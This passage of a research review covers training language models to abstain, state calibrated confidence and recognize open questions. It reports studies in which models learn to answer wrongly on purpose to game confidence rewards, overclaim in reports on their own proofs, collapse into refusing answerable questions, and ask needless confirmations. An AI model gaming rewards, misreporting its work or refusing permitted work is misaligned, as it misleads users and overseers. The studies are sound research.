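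The logic puzzles show a similar pattern. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. At that accuracy, answering every puzzle would still gain slightly at a penalty of 5 but would lose points at 10 or 20. At a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

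Che and colleagues deliberately produced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. They tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from about 100% to less than 1%, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones, which shows that the losses on hard questions had caused it to abstain on both.

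In a single run, a 7B model collapsed just as quickly, abstained on almost everything for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. The researchers had chosen a mixture in which answering everything would lose points, and the model's first word determined whether it answered or abstained. Collapse may be less common with easier questions or when the model can phrase its refusals freely.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem once answers become rare. If seven responses abstain and one answers, the lone answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for a wrong answer is. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even though with a penalty of 4.5 points it should answer only above 82%.

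### A logarithmic objective

In October 2026, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, proposed a way out of the trap called GracefulRL. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns c (between 0 and 1), and a wrong answer earns nothing. Ordinary training maximizes the expected reward:

P(correct) + c · P(abstain)

The researchers prove that as any one outcome becomes almost certain, the gradient (the direction and strength of the push on the model's parameters) shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes. A model that abstains 99.9% of the time therefore gets about a tenth of the push that it would get at 99%. GracefulRL maximizes a different quantity:

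(1 − c) · log P(correct) + c · log P(not wrong)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so when correct answers are rare, the model gains a lot by making them slightly more common. Suppose a model abstains 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% evenly between correct and wrong answers, with c at 0.4. If training can adjust one number for each of the three outcomes, the push toward correct answers is about 0.003 with the expected reward and about 0.6 with the logarithms, which is about 200 times as strong.

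This guarantee assumes exact probabilities, but a training run has to estimate them from a limited number of responses. If none of those responses is correct, the first term has no effect. That may be why the method worked better in a maze experiment when the researchers sampled more attempts.

The new objective also changes what the ideal model does. With the expected reward, it should always abstain when its chance of being right, p, is below c. With the logarithms, it should still answer in a fraction (1 − c) / (1 − p) of cases, which is 22% if c is 0.8 and p is 0.1. The new objective protects against collapse partly by keeping the model guessing, although groups without a correct answer push the model to abstain more often than the formula implies.

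Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on math problems. Each prompt ended with a phrase that set the value of c. The phrases ranged from an instruction to always attempt an answer (c = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (c = 0.8). On AIME, a competition for strong high school students, the larger model's wrong answers fell from 79.1% at c = 0 to 8.9% at c = 0.8, while its correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

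This is a much better trade-off than the other methods achieved on hard questions. But the model could solve at most 21% of these problems, so a loss of 3.1 points is at least one in seven of its correct answers. Even at the most cautious setting, at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong, although a value of 0.8 means the model should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

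The comparison with ordinary training is clearer. With c at 0.4, the 1.7B model learned to abstain on every training problem when trained with a standard algorithm. The same model trained with GracefulRL solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%. In Minesweeper, where the safe option was to avoid mines without finishing the board, a 4B model trained with c at 0.5 won 77% of games and hit a mine in 6%. A model trained only to win won 67% and hit a mine in 17%. Arora and colleagues suggest that playing safe early on leaves the model with boards that are easier to finish.

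The language models in the training experiments described here have at most 8 billion parameters, and most belong to families released in 2024 or 2025. Today's leading models are far more capable and answer more questions correctly from the start, so answering everything is less likely to lose points. Collapse should therefore be rarer for a given penalty, but a developer could recreate the same conditions by using harder questions or a larger penalty.

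### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both parts with a method called RLCR. If a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one as 0, and the model states a confidence of q, then

reward = correctness − (correctness − q)²

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

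p − p · (1 − q)² − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the subtracted square is zero only when q equals p, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That average is then p², so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right. If the chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. By contrast, the adjusted reward that Leng and colleagues used in RLHF pushes stated confidence to one extreme or the other.

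Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, which often left the answer uncertain. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
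|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other questions it halved the error but left a large average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

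Some confidence rewards encourage a model to be wrong on purpose. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when this can happen. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A reward can't be gamed in this way if

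f′(q) = (1 − q) · w(q), g′(q) = −q · w(q), and f(0) ≥ g(0)

for some function w that is never negative. The first two conditions make a small increase in stated confidence worthwhile only while q is below the true chance of being right. The third ensures that at zero confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets all three. If a developer doubled its squared penalty, it would fail the third, and an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn −0.08, less than a deliberate mistake. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with rewards of this kind did learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose.

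Even a reward that meets these conditions can push a model toward overconfidence or underconfidence when training falls short of the optimum. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. With RLCR, stating 90% or 50% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by the same 0.04 points. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Under that formula, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 points and stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05, so understating confidence is safer than overstating it. In their experiments, models trained with the different formulas tended to lean in the predicted directions. A developer could use this to make a medical assistant err on the side of caution.

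### Leaving the decision outside the model

A model that reports its confidence doesn't need to learn when to abstain. A program can withhold any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, and the developer can change the threshold without retraining. Che and colleagues recommend this because a model trained to choose between answering and abstaining can get stuck always doing one or the other, and reporting confidence avoids that problem.

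Experiments have produced conflicting results about which approach works better. Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR with a threshold, at every level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that a model trained with a ternary reward did better than one trained much like RLCR whenever mistakes were penalized.

Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion by measuring separately how well a model answers and how well it chooses which answers to withhold. They compared TruthRL models with the original models plus an outside confidence measure, adjusting the threshold so that both answered the same number of questions. The confidence measure sampled several answers and checked whether they meant the same thing. The original model would have been wrong on 84.6% of the questions this measure screened out, compared with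 84.3% of those on which TruthRL abstained. TruthRL's advantage therefore came from better answers, not from better choices about when to abstain.

The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and used a small classifier on the model's internal activations to determine when to abstain. These systems' error rate on the questions they answered was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of that advantage came from Qwen3 8B, where the difference was 5 points. TruthRL did slightly better on the two older models.

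The method in *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to estimate a solution's chance of success while the model is writing it, and stops the solution as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold. Phi-3, a small model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad math problems when it answered them all. When the method withheld 90% of its solutions, 64% of the rest were correct, compared with 34% for the alternatives tested.

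### The limits of an answer key

All of these methods need an answer key, which open questions lack. GRPO uses it to score each response, KARL uses it to judge whether the model knows the answer, and RLCR uses it to compare confidence with correctness. The outside classifiers also learn from answers marked right or wrong. TIAR's training set had 656 questions, all with known answers.

The caution that models learn this way can still carry over to open questions. Arora and colleagues tested their math model on AbstentionBench, which includes questions whose answers are unknown. The model's F1 score, which rises with appropriate abstention and falls with needless abstention, went from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.59 for a chat model of the same size. On the benchmark's unknown-answer questions, Pan and colleagues' 8B model scored higher than three much larger commercial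 models.

But a model can get these scores by replying "I don't know", which doesn't show the user whether anyone else knows. Sometimes the model could have found the answer itself if asked again. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated a logic puzzle each time their model abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Stated confidence is ambiguous in the same way, because a low number can mean either that nobody knows the answer or only that the model doesn't. A model trained with RLCR might answer "Mozart, 2%" when asked who composed the "Twinkle, Twinkle" tune, which nobody knows, and give the same 2% for its guess at an obscure councillor's birthday, which some people do know.

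## Training models to say that a question is open

Rewarding a model for abstaining teaches it to recognize the limits of its own knowledge. To say correctly that a question is open, it must also learn to recognize when nobody knows the answer. The early experiments that come closest to teaching this mixed open questions with several other kinds of questions. More recent studies have found that strong models can often tell when a question is open, but their ordinary answers tend to obscure that it is.

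### What the answer should contain

Three replies that can sound alike make different claims.

| Reply | What it claims | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The speaker has no answer | The speaker has one |
| "Experts disagree" | Well-informed people give conflicting answers | Nearly all of them agree |
| "Nobody knows" | No one has established an answer | Someone, somewhere, has |

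"No one knows," "experts disagree" and "I don't know" can all be true of the same question. In 2025 no one had proved or disproved the Unique Games Conjecture, specialists disagreed about whether it was true, and a model would not have known the answer either. The composer of the "Twinkle, Twinkle" tune is also unknown, but that doesn't mean historians disagree about who it was. A model that treats the three replies as interchangeable will sometimes report a controversy that doesn't exist, or say that no one knows something when only the model doesn't.

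A good unresolved answer says that the question is open, why it is unsettled, what the best available evidence is, and what would settle it. For example, an answer about who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" could be: "The composer is unknown because no known record names one. The tune was in print by 1761, when Mozart was about five, which rules him out. An earlier manuscript with a name on it could settle the question." The reason, the evidence, and what would settle the question are all specific to it, and a reader can check them.

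### Training on unanswerable questions

Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, built a dataset of 3,437 questions without a definite answer. Crowdworkers wrote each question and explained why its answer is unknown, and at least two of three workers confirmed the category and explanation. The researchers added 3,447 ordinary questions with similar wording, so that a model couldn't separate the two groups by topic alone. Only 437 of the unanswerable questions, about 13%, concerned unsolved problems, such as whether one theory of physics can explain everything. The rest covered subjects such as the future, matters of opinion and imaginary histories.

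They fine-tuned four Llama 2 models on these examples, training them to answer the ordinary questions and, for the rest, to say that the question may be unknown and then give the crowdworker's explanation. F1 in the table combines the share of unanswerable questions a model flagged with the share of its flags that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1 on the new dataset | F1 on SelfAware | Correct answers to ordinary questions |
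|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.56 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.60 | 25% → 21% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 30% → 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.69 | 15% → 24% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.55 → 0.79 | 0.47 → 0.74 | 33% → 22% |

Three of the four models got much better at flagging unanswerable questions, including those in SelfAware, which was not part of the training data. But both chat models lost about a third of their correct answers to ordinary questions. Amayuelas and colleagues call the loss slight and suspect that the models had started to express uncertainty about questions they could answer. This fits one of their examples, in which they asked a fine-tuned model a multiple-choice question about the process of going somewhere. The model first said the question was too vague to answer, then chose the obvious answer, "transporting", anyway.

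The scores also don't show which kind of uncertainty the models learned. A reply counted as uncertain if it closely resembled any phrase on a list that included "I'm not sure", "It is not known", "There is much debate" and "There is no right answer". A model could get a perfect score by saying "I'm not sure" about the theory of everything and "It is not known" about a matter of taste.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, concentrated on the explanation. They started with 5,568 ordinary questions and only 20 hand-written pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, and had the model produce its own training data:

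1. The model rewrote an ordinary question so that it had no answer. For example, a question about the fruit on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy can become one about the animal on top of it.
2. The researchers told the model what was wrong with the new question, and the model wrote a reply explaining the problem.
3. The model scored how far the new question and reply differed in meaning from the original question and answer, and the researchers discarded pairs that were too similar.
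4. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining pairs and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

The training was tested on two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Llama 2. Llama 2's F1 for spotting unanswerable questions rose from 0.43 to 0.63 on one test set and from 0.33 to 0.74 on another, and Vicuna improved by less. Identifying why a question was unanswerable was harder. Even after training, the models' F1 was only 0.40 to 0.45 when choosing among four reasons (the question was incomplete, about the future, based on a false premise, or ambiguous). Human raters found the trained Vicuna's explanations more honest and more helpful than the original's, although its scores on ambiguous questions stayed low.

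This method works because the rewriting creates the flaw. Changing "fruit" to "animal" makes the premise false, so the label is very likely to be right. A rewrite can't make a question open in the same way. "Who wrote the words of 'Twinkle, Twinkle'?" can become "Who composed the tune?", but the new question is open only because the historical record doesn't identify the composer. A model that attributes the tune to Mozart would get the label wrong. Deng and colleagues' filter would miss this mistake because it checks whether the new question differs from the old one, not whether it has an answer. Of their four categories, only questions about the future regularly call for "nobody knows".

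Both experiments trained small models, now several generations old, on example replies instead of preference pairs. They show that the wording is easy to teach. In Amayuelas and colleagues' tests, about 256 examples were enough to improve the base models, and about 512 were enough for the chat models. Neither experiment shows whether models would keep using the wording after a later round of preference training with raters who dislike it.

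### How developers have trained models on uncertain questions

At least one developer has used preference training to encourage an unresolved answer. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness into its Claude 3 models. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on the rankings. Only one trait dealt directly with whether an AI can be sentient, and it described the question as a hard philosophical and empirical one that is still very uncertain. Anthropic writes that it had previously trained models to say they weren't sentient or to avoid the subject.

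In this setup, an AI judge favors the answer that leaves the question open because a written trait describes that kind of answer. No human compares the replies, so any general dislike of doubt among raters has little chance to affect the choice. The post doesn't report how much the training changed Claude's answers or whether it made Claude less definite about unrelated questions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, goes into more detail. It calls Claude's moral status, meaning whether Claude's interests matter for their own sake, "deeply uncertain", partly because people usually infer sentience from similarities to themselves, and Claude resembles humans in different ways than animals do. It adds that if there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, some of the relevant questions may never be fully resolved, and that the cost of caring for AI systems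 could bias people's judgment. This is close to a complete unresolved answer, although it doesn't name a finding that would settle the question.

Anthropic itself chose the question of model sentience and decided that it was open. When a model trained to say that its sentience is uncertain does so, the reply reflects what Anthropic taught it and is weak evidence that the model has weighed the arguments. Training on this one question also does not show that a model can recognize other open questions.

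OpenAI has published tests of a related kind of honesty. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it repeated tests for deceptive behavior it had first discussed in connection with GPT-5, and added tests for two behaviors it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. These were asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Asking for unnecessary confirmation is needlessly cautious, much like calling an easy question uncertain. But these two tests concern how a model carries out a task, and don't measure whether it can tell an open question from a settled one.

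### Correct judgments in unclear answers

Current models can often make that distinction when asked directly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 40 research questions taken from newly accepted conference papers. The papers appeared after the models' training, and the study excluded them from the models' searches, so the questions should have looked unstudied. Each model gave an ordinary answer to a researcher's request. In a separate session with the same search results, it had to answer yes or no when asked whether anyone had studied the question.

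GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. The gap between these two figures was at least 30 percentage points for all six models. In a separate test on questions that an available paper had answered, 88% to 100% of the ordinary answers said clearly that someone had already studied the question.

Zyskind's results are the closest existing evidence on how current models report open questions, and they show the imbalance one would expect if training favored closed answers. They don't identify the cause, because Zyskind tested finished models and did not compare stages of training. Calling a question "unstudied" is also a slightly weaker claim than saying "nobody knows", since someone may have an answer they never published.

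The models rarely gave a plainly false verdict. Most of the unclear answers acknowledged that the question was open but said related work had mostly answered it. One question was whether a language model could use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6-Sol replied, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

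Some caution is reasonable here, because one paper can show that a question has been studied but no search can prove that it hasn't, and GPT-6-Sol separately put the chance of an earlier study at 30%. But in a larger set of constructed questions, a model put that chance at 10% or less in 210 cases, and in 127 of them its ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

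The main problem seems to be how the answers describe the evidence. For the 40 conference questions, the models' answers contained 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of them were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. Replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic also made answers to constructed open questions clearer, reducing the share that hedged from 61% to 33%.

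More capable models had larger gaps. Across 22 models that received the same papers, a general measure of capability correlated at 0.81 with the gap and at 0.65 with the accuracy of the yes-or-no judgments. More capable models remember more papers and so have more related work to bring up, but the association remained after Zyskind accounted for this.

Zyskind's remedy requires no training. A fixed template first states the judgment the model gave separately, then uses the model's separate checks of the cited papers to explain what the closest one leaves unanswered. This raised the share of GPT-6-Astra's answers that plainly left the question open from 8% to 95%. When all six models received the same papers, the template raised the average share from 52% to 92%. Just asking the models to state their judgment first raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question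 sound partly settled.

All 40 questions were open, so a template that called every question open would have scored 100%. This is less of a concern because the separate judgments were 89% to 99% accurate on a mix of studied and unstudied questions. A developer could use the same materials for preference training, with the rebuilt answer as "chosen" and the ordinary one as "rejected". As long as the mix included studied questions, the pairs would reward accurate reporting rather than calling every question open.

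### What models report after trying to solve an open problem

Being honest is harder for a model that has worked on an open problem, because it can present an incomplete proof as a finished one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study shapes. On August 12, 2026, the model gave a probability of success for each one, and by September 1 it had attempted them all.

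| Outcome | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| Partial progress, with no claim of a solution | 75 |
| Settled by the model after its forecast | 9 |
| Settled by other people's work after the forecast | 3 |
| Already settled before the forecast | 8 |
| No clear true-or-false question | 5 |

In three quarters of the cases, the final report left the conjecture open. The researchers' procedure encouraged this, because each record had to state the smallest remaining obstacle, and a second instance of the model checked the assumptions, calculations and scope of every claimed solution before the researchers accepted it. The 75 reports therefore show what a model can do with these checks, and are weaker evidence of how it would report its own work without them.

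The model's forecasts were much less cautious. For the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open on August 12, it gave an average probability of success of 62%, which would mean settling about 54, but it settled only 9, or 10%. It had often mistaken a promising first step for most of a proof. For example, it gave one conjecture a 90% chance and then reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing between problems. When a conjecture the model settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher forecast in about 71% of pairs.

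In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the final reports of seven models on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. They expected each report to separate established results from guesses and remaining gaps. Four AI graders checked whether each report claimed more than its argument supported, for example by treating a finite set of checked cases as proof of a general rule. The table gives the share of reports in which each grader found an overclaim.

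| Model that wrote the report | Grader: GPT-5.6-Sol | Grader: Kimi-K3 | Grader: GLM-5.3 | Grader: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 10% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46% | 40% | 73% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30% | 73% | 93% | 77% |

All four graders found far fewer overclaims from the two OpenAI models than from Kimi-K3 or GLM-5.3-Flash, so overclaiming is avoidable in current models. Its frequency is harder to estimate, because the graders disagreed by more than 60 points about the same reports from GLM-5.3-Flash. No human experts checked the graders' findings.

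GPT-6-Astra did very well here but had the largest gap in Zyskind's study. The two tasks differ. A report on an attempted proof describes the model's own work, and Li and colleagues told the models to state what was missing. People who ask whether a question is new usually don't give that instruction.

### Calling settled questions open

Khaitan and colleagues also found the opposite mistake. Of the eight conjectures that were already settled before the forecasts, the model marked three as solved and described the other five as open. Those five were about 5% of the conjectures it called open, even though the researchers had asked for problems with no solution in the literature.

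False claims that a question is open are easy to overlook. A rater can check the claim that Mozart composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" and find that it was published in 1761, when he was five. To show that "nobody knows who composed it" is false, the rater has to find a source that names the composer. The claim that nobody knows also sounds modest, so readers may be less inclined to check it. A student who believes such a claim may give up on a question that a library could answer, and a mathematician may spend months proving a theorem that has already been proved.

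Models seem to make this mistake mostly when they haven't found the answer. When the paper that answered a question was available, the models in Zyskind's study nearly always reported it. The risk is greater when a model stops looking too soon, and Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *OpenFrontiers* that some do. They gave seven AI agents up to three hours each on 50 research problems in mathematics, 40 of them settled in 2026. To succeed, an agent had to write a proof that two checking programs accepted.

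When the agents could decide when to stop, the two GPT-6 models typically ended an attempt within about four minutes, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 within half a minute. The researchers then reran the test, telling agents that stopped early how much time remained and what they could try next.

| Agent | Solved without web access: free to stop | Told to continue | Solved with web access: free to stop | Told to continue |
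|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 13 |

The figures are out of the 40 settled problems. With web access, the agents usually succeeded by finding the published solution, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rise from 6 to 24 means that it had often stopped when it could still have found a solution. Persistence didn't help GLM-5.3, which had already worked for an hour and a half on a typical problem before anyone told it to continue. Without web access, most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's extra time was also unproductive, and in 41 of 50 attempts it stalled, repeating that it could make no further progress.

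An agent that stops early isn't necessarily claiming that the problem is open, and nobody asked these agents whether it was. But an agent can truthfully report "I made no progress" after 24 seconds or after three hours, and a reader may take either report as a sign that nobody can solve the problem. If training rewarded agents for saying "nobody knows" on the basis of a failed attempt, it would favor the agent that quits first.

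### What a reward for openness would need

A developer can check whether a model is right to call a question open, even though the question has no known answer. For a conjecture, the developer can compare the model's reply with a record of whether anyone had settled it by a given date. If the record is reliable, training could reward a correct reply of "the question is open" much as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a correct number.

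Such a record needs dates. Yao and colleagues' collection of 12,151 problem records gives each problem's status, the source of that status and the date to which it applies. The collection labels 46% of the records "unassessed" instead of "open" because their sources make no claim about the problem's current status. A developer could train on the dated "open" labels and either leave out the unassessed problems or reward a model for saying that their status is unclear. The developer would still have to check the "open" labels, since they only repeat what the sources claim.

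The labels would also need frequent updates. By the time Khaitan and colleagues reported their results, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had settled nine of the 87 clearly stated conjectures that were open when it made its forecasts, and other researchers had settled three more. The model had chosen problems that looked solvable, so most open questions will stay open longer than these. But four problems in an early version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark also moved from "open" to "solved" during 2026.

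The reward must also penalize the model for calling a settled question open. Suppose a true statement that a question is open scores 1 point, a false one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. The model should then call a question open only when it is more than 75% sure that it is, the same threshold as for guessing an answer under that penalty. Without the penalty, it would learn to say "nobody knows" constantly.

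Suppose there is a 60% chance that the question is open and, if it is settled, a 50% chance that the model's answer is right. The answer then has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering scores 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, on average. If "nobody knows" earns 1 point when the question is open and loses 3 when it is settled, it scores 0.6 − 1.2, which is also −0.6. "I don't know" scores 0, so it is the best reply. If the chance that the question is open rises to 90%, "nobody knows" scores 0.6 and is the best reply. A model can therefore learn the difference between the two replies from a reward that scores them separately, but not from the ternary rewards used for abstention.

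The mixture of training questions matters too. Amayuelas and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but users probably ask far more answerable ones. Suppose a model calls 90% of open questions open, but also 5% of settled ones. If half of all questions are open, the model is right 95% of the time when it calls a question open. If only 2% are open, it is right 27% of the time. A developer should therefore test on a realistic mixture and include settled questions that look open. For example, "Who wrote the words of 'Twinkle, Twinkle'?" would pair well with the question about the tune, because a model can't get both right by learning that questions about old songs have no answer.

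A grader that checks only whether the question is open would still let a model attach invented reasons to a correct "nobody knows". It would also give full credit to a bare statement that the question is open, which Nie and colleagues told their UQ judges to reject. The grader therefore has to assess the reasons too. Some of this is fairly routine, such as looking up the 1761 date or comparing a cited paper with the claim about it. It is probably better to do these checks one at a time, since in Zyskind's results the models caught most of their own overstatements when they examined each paper separately.

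Deciding whether the evidence leaves a question unsettled takes more expertise. A grader has to notice when an argument proves only a special case, or when any specialist could fill in a missing step. The disagreements among Li and colleagues' graders suggest that AI judges aren't yet consistent enough to do this alone. Developers could start with questions for which experts have written down why the answer is unknown and what would settle it, and have the judge compare the model's reasons with the experts'.
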